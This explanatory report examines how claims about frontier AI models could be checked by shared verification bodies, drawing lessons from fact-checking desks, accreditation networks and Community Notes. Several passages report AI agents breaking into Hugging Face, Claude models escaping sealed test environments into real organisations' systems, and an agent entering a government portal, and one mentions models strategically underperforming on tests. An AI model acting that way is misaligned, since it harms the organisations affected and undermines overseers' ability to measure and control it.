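# Shared bodies for checking claims about frontier AI

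## Which claims about AI need checking, and who can check them

AI companies publish many claims about their products, such as how well a new model does on tests, what it has discovered, how dangerous it is, and what it did when something went wrong. Governments, customers and investors act on these claims, but often only the company holds the evidence. A shared verification body is an organisation, or a network of organisations under common rules, that checks claims by several AI companies on behalf of outsiders. The companies have begun to discuss one, and on 15 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it was working on a standards body with its rivals Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms.

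Most of the claims at issue concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so models drop out of the category as newer ones arrive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Customers can use these models only over the internet, and outsiders cannot download them to examine how they work.

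A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on the model, but also on its harness (the software that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts) and on elicitation (the effort testers put into getting its best performance). The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, so some benchmark owners withhold them from developers. A benchmark withheld in this way is called a held-out test.

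A company usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the tests it ran before release and the conclusions it drew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics including chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, hacking skill, and how the model behaves when it operates a computer by itself. According to one reader's notes on Anthropic's evaluations, *Section 2*, a system card covers one new model, while a risk report covers all of the company's models. Companies write both documents themselves and revise them. Two days after Anthropic issued its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected several figures that had named one model instead of the other.

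### Five kinds of claim

The simplest kind of claim is a test score. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of programming work, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). TecAdmin repeats Anthropic's number but warns readers to treat vendors' benchmark figures as claims rather than independent tests. A checker needs the tasks, the test harness and access to the same version of the model, but the scoring rule is already set.

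A claimed discovery has no such rule. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a capsid, the protein shell that carries a gene therapy, and that in the company's own tests it accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. To confirm this, structural biologists would first have to settle what counts as accurate, whether those 34 are a fair sample, whether the method is new, and how much of it came from the people involved. Claims about test scores and discoveries are both capability claims, meaning claims about what a system can do.

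A safety claim is a statement that a system, or a company's handling of it, keeps a given risk below a given level. For example, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a level it labels CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2).

Accounts of incidents are claims about the past, and checking them requires transcripts, logs and interviews with staff. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model acts on its own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations. METR, a research nonprofit, documented the first case with Redwood Research and is investigating the second, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI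 from going rogue*. A checker must also look out for incidents that nobody has reported. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for Medicare statistics three months earlier, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The last kind of claim concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic states in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the speed of its own development work. To test that, an outsider would need months of the company's internal records and an estimate of how fast the same staff would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe directly. This is probably the hardest of the five kinds to check and the one that matters most to fears of runaway progress.

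These kinds of claims depend on each other. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" in its risk assessment after the recent incident disclosures. An error in an account of an incident can therefore lead to an error in a safety claim.

### Taking a safety claim apart

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), several dozen people from AI companies, universities and institutes, wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in response to ethics principles that developers had published but that outsiders could not hold them to. They complained that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on the likelihood of its being true, and they proposed ten mechanisms to improve matters, the first of which was a task force on how to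 conduct and fund third-party audits. Cotra made a similar complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), judging companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly.

The 2020 group borrowed a scheme from nuclear and aviation engineering that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument linking the two. The scheme works well on claims such as "this model poses low risk of helping to make biological weapons". Companies word this claim more carefully. Anthropic considers the help that Claude Sonnet 5 would give to people otherwise unable to develop such weapons "limited", and adds a statement of uncertainty.

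Checking a claim of "low risk" requires knowing which model it refers to. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the claim could be true of only one of them. Safeguards also change after release, so a finding may describe a product that customers no longer use.

The tests themselves also need checking. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, gives the example of an exam on pathogens, which may measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. It is somewhat reassuring when a model fails a good test, but passing or failing a bad one is little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

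Elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, is a particular concern in tests of dangerous abilities. A company that advertises a programming score has good reason to get the best performance it can from its model. In a test of dangerous abilities, the comfortable result is a low score, and a tester can get one by allowing the model too little time, too few tools or too few attempts. The model may also underperform strategically, which Brundage and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, expect to be more likely in more capable systems. A checker therefore has to ask how hard the testers tried, because the score alone does not show this.

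In 2026 Anthropic reworded the definition of its CB-2 threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, the older text referred to assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The newer text requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording appears harder for a model to meet, so a reader comparing "below CB-2" across two cards should know which wording each one used.

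The last thing to check is the judgement that connects the results to the conclusion. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned largely by comparison: the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is reasonable, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence. It "may opt to get independent expert opinion", according to the company's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the terminology from 2020, the version, the tests and the elicitation belong to the evidence, the threshold belongs to the claim, and the judgement is the argument. An outsider would still need to check that argument after reproducing every number in a system card.

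### Why the public cannot check for itself

Three different obstacles stand in the way, and people who call for "transparency" or "independent testing" often have only one of them in mind.

The first problem is lack of expertise. Anyone can read much of a system card, but few readers can tell whether its experiments support its conclusion. They need competent people with no stake in the answer to read and explain the evidence, and more access would not help them. Those people need enough published detail to disagree with one another. This is the main concern of Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Her standard is that outside scientists should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on hard scientific questions. She admits that METR fell short of this, since it described its methods but did not publish its prompts and code.

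Some claims are hard to check because companies keep training methods, internal records and the models themselves confidential, sometimes for good commercial reasons. The remedy is to give checkers access under a duty of confidence, much as an accountant sees a firm's books and publishes only an opinion. The public then receives a conclusion without most of the evidence, so it has to rely on the checker's independence. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists the decisions over which a developer must give up some control for checkers to be truly independent: who does the checking and how much they are paid, which questions they ask, what they may see, and what happens to their findings.

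Some evidence is dangerous to share widely. A full account of how a model helped testers past a difficult step in making a pathogen would help other readers past it too. A confidentiality agreement with an ordinary auditor does not solve this, because the auditor may lack the security to protect the evidence and the knowledge to assess it. Anderljung and colleagues observed that perhaps only a few government bodies have expertise in biological weapons. Such evidence should therefore go to a small number of vetted specialists working in secure conditions, with a rule on what they may publish. The Financial Express opinion column *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the company, decide what the public version omits, and that the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and the existence of any serious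 disagreement stay on the record. Without such a rule, a company could withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it hazardous, and no outsider could tell.

Each remedy fails or does harm when applied to the wrong obstacle. Publishing everything would address Cotra's concern, but it would be reckless for pathogen experiments. Secure government testing suits those experiments, but it would be a poor way to check a programming score that anyone with the questions could reproduce. The biological claim faces all three obstacles, which makes it a hard one for a shared body to check. Cotra's case for open evidence is stronger for claims about loss of control, which involve fewer dangerous details.

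### Verifying, evaluating, auditing and regulating

In public debate, people confuse verification, evaluation, auditing and regulation. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the first three in their 2026 paper. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim. An audit, as the term is used here, checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. How much confidence an audit deserves depends on its depth, which the paper grades in four AI Assurance Levels. Regulation is the job of governments, which set binding rules and punish those who break them.

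Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 card that it is deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. An evaluator (an organisation outside the company that tests its models or examines its practices) could verify this by comparing the two configurations, but that would not show whether the safeguards work. To find that out, the evaluator would have specialists try to get round them. An auditor would also ask whether Anthropic's own policy required stronger safeguards, who approved the decision, and on what evidence. Only a government could forbid the release or require a licence for it.

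Several arrangements lie between a private check and a legal ban. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes voluntary certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. It distinguishes this from mandatory certification before release, which amounts to licensing. A government can also license the checkers instead of the models.

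Anderljung and colleagues made a related distinction in 2023, when they argued for "external scrutiny" of AI developers. They wrote that outsiders can verify what developers say and can also uncover what developers do not know or would rather not find out. To show why claims need verifying, they cited the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. To uncover unknown problems, they wanted outsiders to have a "searching attitude", closer to a scientist's than to an auditor's, because companies can game checklists, as Volkswagen did when it built cars that met emissions limits only under test. They also asked for at least six months of outside testing before release, about as long as OpenAI's GPT-4 had spent in pre-deployment evaluation. In 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than seven weeks after the date on the card for Opus 5.5. At that pace, six months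 of testing would take longer than the model's time as the company's best.

Cotra argues most strongly for the second task. She thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing when companies make so few precise claims about loss of control, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence. She is probably right about that risk. Her objection is weaker for test scores, incident accounts and claims about which safeguards are running, because these are already specific enough to be wrong.

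### Repeating a test and replacing it

An outsider can test a developer's claim using the developer's own method, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, or using a different method, which it calls a robustness assessment.

Confirmation takes three forms. In replication, the assessor reruns the developer's test, ideally with the same prompts and scoring and nearly the same version of the model. This catches errors in the original run and shows whether the result depends on small choices of wording, though some mismatch is normal because a model's answers vary from run to run. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether the test measures what the developer says it measures, without rerunning it. In a holistic review, the assessor checks the reasoning from results to conclusion for flaws, such as treating an absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.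 All three forms examine the developer's own work, and replication misses whatever the original test missed. If a test on pathogens measures only textbook knowledge, repeating it perfectly will produce the same misleading score.

In a robustness assessment, the outside assessor chooses the method. This may be an open-ended study using the assessor's own tasks, or an adversarial test in which people try to defeat the safeguards. Agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the developer can say that the assessor elicited the model's capabilities poorly or tested something else, and the Forum concedes that there are no technical standards for settling such disputes.

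The two approaches also need different access. A replicator needs the developer's documentation down to the scoring rubric, while a robustness assessor needs much less documentation but longer and freer use of the model, sometimes with safeguards removed. The Forum represents the companies that grant this access, and it recommends sharing only the minimum necessary information. Its taxonomy is still useful when a company announces that outsiders have "confirmed" its findings, because the reader can ask whether they repeated the company's test, read its documents or ran their own test.

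### One body or several

*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The simplest argument for a shared body is that it would end this self-grading. A developer profits from an early release and also decides whether the release is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. A second argument is that a shared body could reduce duplicated work. Each developer now negotiates its own contracts with evaluators, and each large customer has to form its own view of the same few models. One trusted assessment could serve them all. A shared body could also make results comparable, which they often are not when every evaluator designs its own study.

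How far a shared body would reduce self-grading depends on who runs it. If the AI companies founded, funded and governed it, they would be grading one another's work instead of their own. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has publicly proposed a similar arrangement in which competing laboratories test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also share an interest in keeping standards low enough for all of them to meet.

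A shared body could become a single point of failure. Enron's auditors missed a vast fraud, which Anderljung and colleagues attributed to dependence on management, formulaic standards and weak oversight. If a single body checked the whole AI industry and had the same defects, it would fail for every company at once, and its approval would make the public less watchful in the meantime. It might also settle on one set of tests, which developers would learn to pass. Anderljung and colleagues instead recommended that several independent teams compete, with pay that rewards those who expose flaws.

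The other fear is that the largest companies will capture the bodies that check claims. NTIA recorded the worry that compulsory certification would favour incumbents, who can afford it. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that American courts had consistently refused to accept safety as a defence for anticompetitive conduct. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked for a narrow waiver of competition law so that frontier companies can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of that law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they could look like "moat digging".

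Few organisations can check these claims, and very few people know about both AI and biological weapons, so it makes sense to pool these experts in a shared body. But once most of them work there, hardly anyone outside it will have the expertise to catch its mistakes.

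## How fact-checkers are organised: a central desk, an accredited network, a crowd

Journalists have been checking politicians' statements and internet rumours for about thirty years, and have organised the work in several ways. A central desk is a single newsroom or institute that issues its own verdicts. An accredited network sets a common code for many such desks and leaves the verdicts to them. A crowd is a group of volunteers whose opinions are combined by a formula. Claims about AI are harder to check than most political claims because the evidence is often private, but the news business has a long record of what goes wrong when several people check the same claim.

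### The central desk

A desk begins by choosing a claim. Full Fact, a British charity, looks for topics of national interest that its staff know well and that have reference sources, while the American site Snopes follows what its readers want to know, according to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020). Different desks rarely make the same choices. Of 880 sentences collected from the 2016 American presidential debates, only one was picked by all nine fact-checking organisations.

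Reporters then gather evidence. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how the American site FactCheck.org asks the speaker to support the claim and also consults sources it trusts. If the speaker produces good evidence, FactCheck.org does not mark the claim as true on its site. Readers therefore see only the claims it found fault with, which can make speakers look less reliable than they are.

Several people usually settle the verdict. At PolitiFact, another American desk, reporters and editors agree on a rating from a six-level scale. At FactCheck.org, a four-person team reviews each statement. At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three experts check the claim and the whole team decides the verdict.

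A desk also has to correct its mistakes. Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* quotes a May 2021 notice in which PolitiFact withdrew a September 2020 verdict on the origin of the Covid virus. The verdict had relied partly on researchers who asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus. By the following spring, more people disputed that assertion, and PolitiFact removed the article from its database pending a review. Consensus among editors gives little protection against this kind of error, because they all read the same sources.

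With a central desk, readers know who is responsible for a verdict and where to complain. But a desk needs experts and time, so it can check only a small part of what circulates, and it lasts only as long as its owner wants it. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after almost twenty years when its longtime writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab (2026), which counts fact-checking projects around the world.

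### The accredited network

An accredited network assesses fact-checking organisations against a shared code and leaves verdicts on the news to them. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit, introduced its code in 2016. According to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, signatories commit to nonpartisanship, clear sourcing, transparent funding, a public methodology and an open corrections policy. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has similar rules. Its *European Code of Standards* covers methodology, ethics and transparency, and obliges members to disclose their structure, funding and partnership agreements.

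An applicant to the IFCN submits evidence for each criterion, and an outside assessor marks it. In June 2018, for example, the Irish site TheJournal.ie gave its company number and Press Council of Ireland membership as proof of registration, and the assessor, Margot Susca, marked it "fully compliant" (IFCN, 2018). That year, the IFCN began publishing everything applicants submit and what the assessors recommend (Poynter, 2018).

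Assessors are experts on the media of the applicant's country, and they do only the initial screening. IFCN's *The advisory board* describes an unpaid board that helps oversee the process, some of whose members come from signatory organisations. Fact-checkers therefore take part in accrediting fact-checkers, much as AI companies would take part in the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing. Outsiders can at least use the published files to see whether the assessors have been lenient.

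The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) sends each application to two independent assessors, who work blind, and its Governance Body makes the final decision, according to Full Fact's *International networks*. EFCSN says the assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the political context in which the applicant publishes.

Accreditation expires unless the member renews it, so a fact-checker can lose its status without anyone bringing a case against it. The EFCSN reviews its members every two years. The IFCN normally reviews its signatories every year, but moves them to a two-year cycle after five successful renewals. In one recent year it reviewed 226 applications, 165 of them from existing signatories, and certified 116. Some of the others were probably still in progress, since a review takes about six months on average. The IFCN then had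 182 signatories in 57 countries.

A member can also lose its membership after a complaint. Anyone who believes that a European member has significantly breached the code can complain to the Governance Body if the member's own response does not satisfy them. EFCSN will not examine a single article unless it amounts to a significant breach. This limit is sensible for a small office with many members, but it means that accreditation certifies a checker's procedures and not its individual verdicts, which can be wrong even when the checker follows every rule in the code.

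A desk that checked AI companies' claims could probably apply to the IFCN. The *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* is open to organisations that regularly report on the accuracy of statements by public figures and "major institutions". Under the 2018 criteria, an applicant had to exist exclusively for fact-checking or be a distinct project of a media house or research institution, so an evaluator that also sold testing services to AI companies would have had to set up its fact-checking separately.

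### How Facebook divided the work

Accreditation became more valuable when Facebook, now part of Meta, required it of its fact-checking partners. Facebook's programme with outside fact-checkers started in December 2016 and was running in ten countries by April 2018, Poynter (2018) reported. The fact-checkers reviewed viral posts and debunked the false ones, but Facebook decided what happened to those posts and limited their spread in its News Feed. Facebook also chose its partners. The IFCN explained that signing its code was necessary for joining the programme but not sufficient.

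This arrangement spared Facebook from ruling on the truth and gave small newsrooms influence over a huge platform, but Meta could end it alone. In 2025 Meta dropped third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced a crowd system modelled on X's Community Notes. The checkers kept their accreditation, but nothing in the codes obliged a platform to act on their verdicts. By the Duke Reporters' Lab's count, more than 30 fact-checking projects worldwide stopped posting that year and only 10 opened. On 1 June 2026 there were 437, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Meta's withdrawal may account for some of the closures. A shared verification body for AI would be in a similar position if its findings mattered only because companies had agreed to act on them.

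### The crowd

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. To join, a person must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a short note to go under it, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who normally disagree find it helpful.

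The difficulty is to know who normally disagrees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, solved this with a formula that predicts how a rater *u* will rate a note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The term μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the note suits the rater's views and negative when it does not. The program infers the viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The note's own score, i_n, measures how helpful people find it beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.

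For example, suppose that μ is 0.5, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0) and that each holds one of two opposite viewpoints, +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 rates note A helpful (1), and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful (0). A slant of 0.5 and a score of 0 reproduce these ratings, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both groups rate note B helpful, which requires a slant of 0 and a score of 0.5. If nine in ten raters were at +1, note A would get 90% helpful ratings, enough to pass the 84% threshold that Birdwatch used at first, but its score would still be 0.

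In practice the ratings never fit so neatly, so the program looks for the values that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, i_u and i_n than on the viewpoints and slants, so the program explains a rating by viewpoint where it can. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its score was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if the score was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. The program then dropped raters who had written poor notes or whose early ratings had too often differed from the outcome, and recalculated the scores. This removed about half of the raters.

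In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out a weakness in the formula, which gives all raters equal influence once it has adjusted for viewpoint. A rater who reads the sources carefully therefore counts no more than one who glances at the note.

The crowd also makes corrections, because contributors can keep rating a note after it appears. This lets them withdraw a bad note, but it also lets an organised group remove a good one. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and about a day later the note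 lost its status. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. AI companies also have large followings, including employees and investors with money at stake, who could rate down a note criticising a new model in the same way.

X publishes the ratings and the program that scores notes from them, so anyone can check how the crowd reached its verdict. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the calculation and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Few newsrooms could offer this kind of check, since an editorial meeting leaves no data to rerun. But the check confirms only that X applied its formula correctly, and the notes could still be wrong.

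### How accurate and how fast the crowd is

The best-known results on Community Notes measure its influence on readers. In a survey of Twitter users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a highly scored note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post alone. In a trial on the site, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. A persuasive but mistaken note could have had the same effects.

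Evidence on accuracy is thinner. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about Covid vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But contributors writing about vaccines can draw on a large body of published research, and they would have much less to work with when writing about an unreleased model.

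Crowd fact-checking has been slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found a median delay of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note. Voting took another 7.2 hours, and 87.9% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict either way.

X has tried to speed this up by letting AI programs write notes since September 2025. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day had risen by 86% a year later. One program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, the program was first 60% of the time. People still do all the rating, which has become the bottleneck. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, and more than half of the notes still awaiting a decision have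 fewer. All of these figures come from employees of SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and built the Community Writer, so they are a company's claims about its own AI product, though the company has published the program's code.

The crowd also seems to prefer claims that it can refute cleanly. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters were more likely to say that a note was missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or badly sourced. The effect was small, but it matters for AI because the most important safety claims rarely have a short and complete rebuttal. A fair note on "this model poses low risk" would have to say that the tests were incomplete, and raters might well mark the note down for missing key points.

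### How often separate checkers agree

Checkers in a network can catch one another's mistakes only if they sometimes examine the same claim, and news fact-checkers seldom do. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 fact-checks in English from 39 accredited organisations. Of nearly 114,000 distinct claims, only 2,977 (2.6%) were checked by more than one organisation. The paper's automatic matching will have missed some repeated claims, but an earlier study in 95 languages also found that only about 10% of claims had been checked more than once.

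When two desks check the same claim, their ratings match about two times in three. PolitiFact and the *Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims in a comparison summarised by Altuncu and colleagues. Five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 during the 2022 presidential election. The largest of these comparisons, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had examined between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 521, or 69.6%.

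Lee and colleagues then read the 228 pairs whose ratings differed. They attributed 98 to the rating scales, because Snopes uses labels such as "Scam" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks. Another 57 pairs involved claims that were similar but not the same, and 59 differed in focus. For example, both organisations checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because salaries had not changed but the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. After these adjustments and a few for timing, only one real contradiction remained.

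Agreement was only 69.6%, yet there was just one contradiction in 749, because professional checkers often differ on how false a statement is but almost never call the same statement true and false. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in how the *Post* and PolitiFact had treated Donald Trump's false and misleading statements, with moderate agreement on the degree of deception and nearly complete agreement on the overall verdict. This is less reassuring for AI, where people often argue about degree, such as whether a model gives "limited" help with a biological weapon or enough to cross a company's threshold.

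The *Post* also checked 77.4% of the Trump statements that PolitiFact checked, so overlap can be high when two desks follow the same speaker. The few frontier AI companies each make their main claims when they release a model. Members of a network of AI checkers could therefore check the same claims as each other much more often than news organisations do, if they had the staff and access.

A crowd's ratings can come close to those of professional fact-checkers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks read only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated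 with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with one another.

This result is encouraging for the use of crowds, but it also shows that three careful professionals can differ noticeably. The study used the professionals' judgments as its standard, so its results don't establish who was right when the crowd disagreed with them. Laypeople can judge a headline partly from general knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't cover how a model behaved in a private test.

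High agreement among professional fact-checks may also result from counting the same article more than once. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared volunteers' notes with replies in which users had linked to professional fact-checks. When a tweet had several notes, on average 83.1% of them agreed with the majority verdict, compared with 97.9% for linked fact-checks. However, two users replying to the same tweet may have linked to the same article, which would count as agreement without providing a second opinion.

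### What a second and a third opinion are worth

Suppose that every claim is either true or false, and that three checkers judge a claim independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. Their verdict is decided by majority. All three are right with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

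This holds only if the checkers err independently. Suppose instead that in half the cases all three rely on the same data from the company, and so err together. In those cases they are right 80% of the time, the same as one checker. Their overall accuracy is then the average of 89.6% and 80%, which is 84.8%, so the shared data halves the benefit of adding two more checkers.

Adding more checkers does not fix this. Five independent checkers would be right 94.2% of the time, but only 87.1% if they shared their data in half the cases. Even a very large network could not exceed 90%, because accuracy in the cases with shared data would stay at 80%. Three checkers with wholly independent evidence would come close to that limit.

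Shared data also makes agreement among checkers misleading, so a network helps only as far as its members' evidence is independent. Three independent checkers are unanimous 52% of the time and wrong in 1.5% of those cases. If they share data half the time, they are unanimous 76% of the time and wrong in 13.7% of those cases. The public would see the experts agree more often, but each unanimous verdict would be about nine times as likely to be wrong.

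Altuncu and colleagues criticise simple majority voting for assuming that all fact-checkers are equally credible, equally thorough and free of political bias. They would give better checkers more weight. That would help when careless checkers outvote careful ones, but not when careful checkers have all received the same faulty data.

The same problem limits the Community Notes formula. It adjusts for raters' viewpoints to prevent a large group of like-minded people from carrying a vote. This deals with errors that come from shared politics but not those that come from a shared source, because people on the left and the right can read the same misleading press release and both find it convincing. A growing share of notes comes from one AI program, the Community Writer, which adds another common source of error. It drafts its notes with versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's own model, so Grok could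 write the correction to a doubtful claim about Grok. Human raters would still have to approve the note, but Grok would have written it and chosen its sources.

For AI claims, where each evaluator got its evidence matters more than how many evaluators endorse a finding. Three evaluators who read the same company transcripts provide little more independent evidence than one. Robustness assessments, in which each evaluator chooses its own method, would make them more independent. But all three would still depend on the company to give them the right version of the model, and a mistake there would mislead them all.

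### What carries over to claims about AI

The fact-checkers' most useful habit is keeping a log. Altuncu and colleagues could compare 39 organisations because fact-checks contain much the same information. One entry in their collection, from Science Feedback, lists the claim (that HAARP, an American research installation, caused recent floods), the date, the author, the verdict "Incorrect" and a link to the full report. An entry for an AI claim would also need the exact version of the model, the test conditions and the company's wording of any threshold on that date. With such a log, readers would have seen at once that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons.

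An AI log should record the claims that pass as well as those that fail. News desks differ widely in how often they publish passing claims. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes's articles rated a claim true or mostly true, against 10.95% of PolitiFact's. Nobody could tell from these figures which site's targets were more honest. If the log listed only failures, a company that submitted many claims for checking would look worse than one that submitted none.

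A right of reply also carries over to claims about AI, but the company replying may be the checker's only source. FactCheck.org asks politicians for their evidence, and it can also consult public records and people independent of the politician. A checker of AI claims should publish the company's reply next to the verdict and say which parts of the verdict depend on it.

Publishing the method is harder for AI than for news, but still largely possible. A checker can publish its scoring rules, rating scale and reasons for choosing a claim while keeping held-out test questions secret. The IFCN posts assessors' marks for each criterion, a practice that would suit a body that accredits AI evaluators and would cost little.

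Corrections need more care than news desks usually give them. PolitiFact removed a Covid verdict from its database. It would be better to leave a withdrawn verdict in place with a dated notice, so that anyone who relied on it can see what changed. A verdict on an AI model should also lapse when the company replaces the version it covers, even if the verdict was right.

These fact-checkers rely on public evidence, which is missing when an AI company describes a private safety test. Anyone who doubts PolitiFact on congressional pay can look up the salaries, and a contributor rating a note on X can open the link it cites, but someone who doubts the company's account has no such source to check. A crowd would be of little use there, though it could still help check published test scores and exaggerated advertising.

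Accreditation would not fill the gap by itself. Some American laws and proposals would accredit AI auditors, and a network of government institutes already tests some models for dangerous capabilities. But an AI evaluator usually needs the company's permission to see the logs or test a model without its safeguards, whereas a fact-checker can check a speech without the politician's permission. If companies can choose which accredited checkers to admit, as Facebook chose among the IFCN's signatories, they can favour the more lenient ones. A checker they turn away would have to judge a safety claim from the company's summary, like everyone else outside the company.

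## Checking a test score: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

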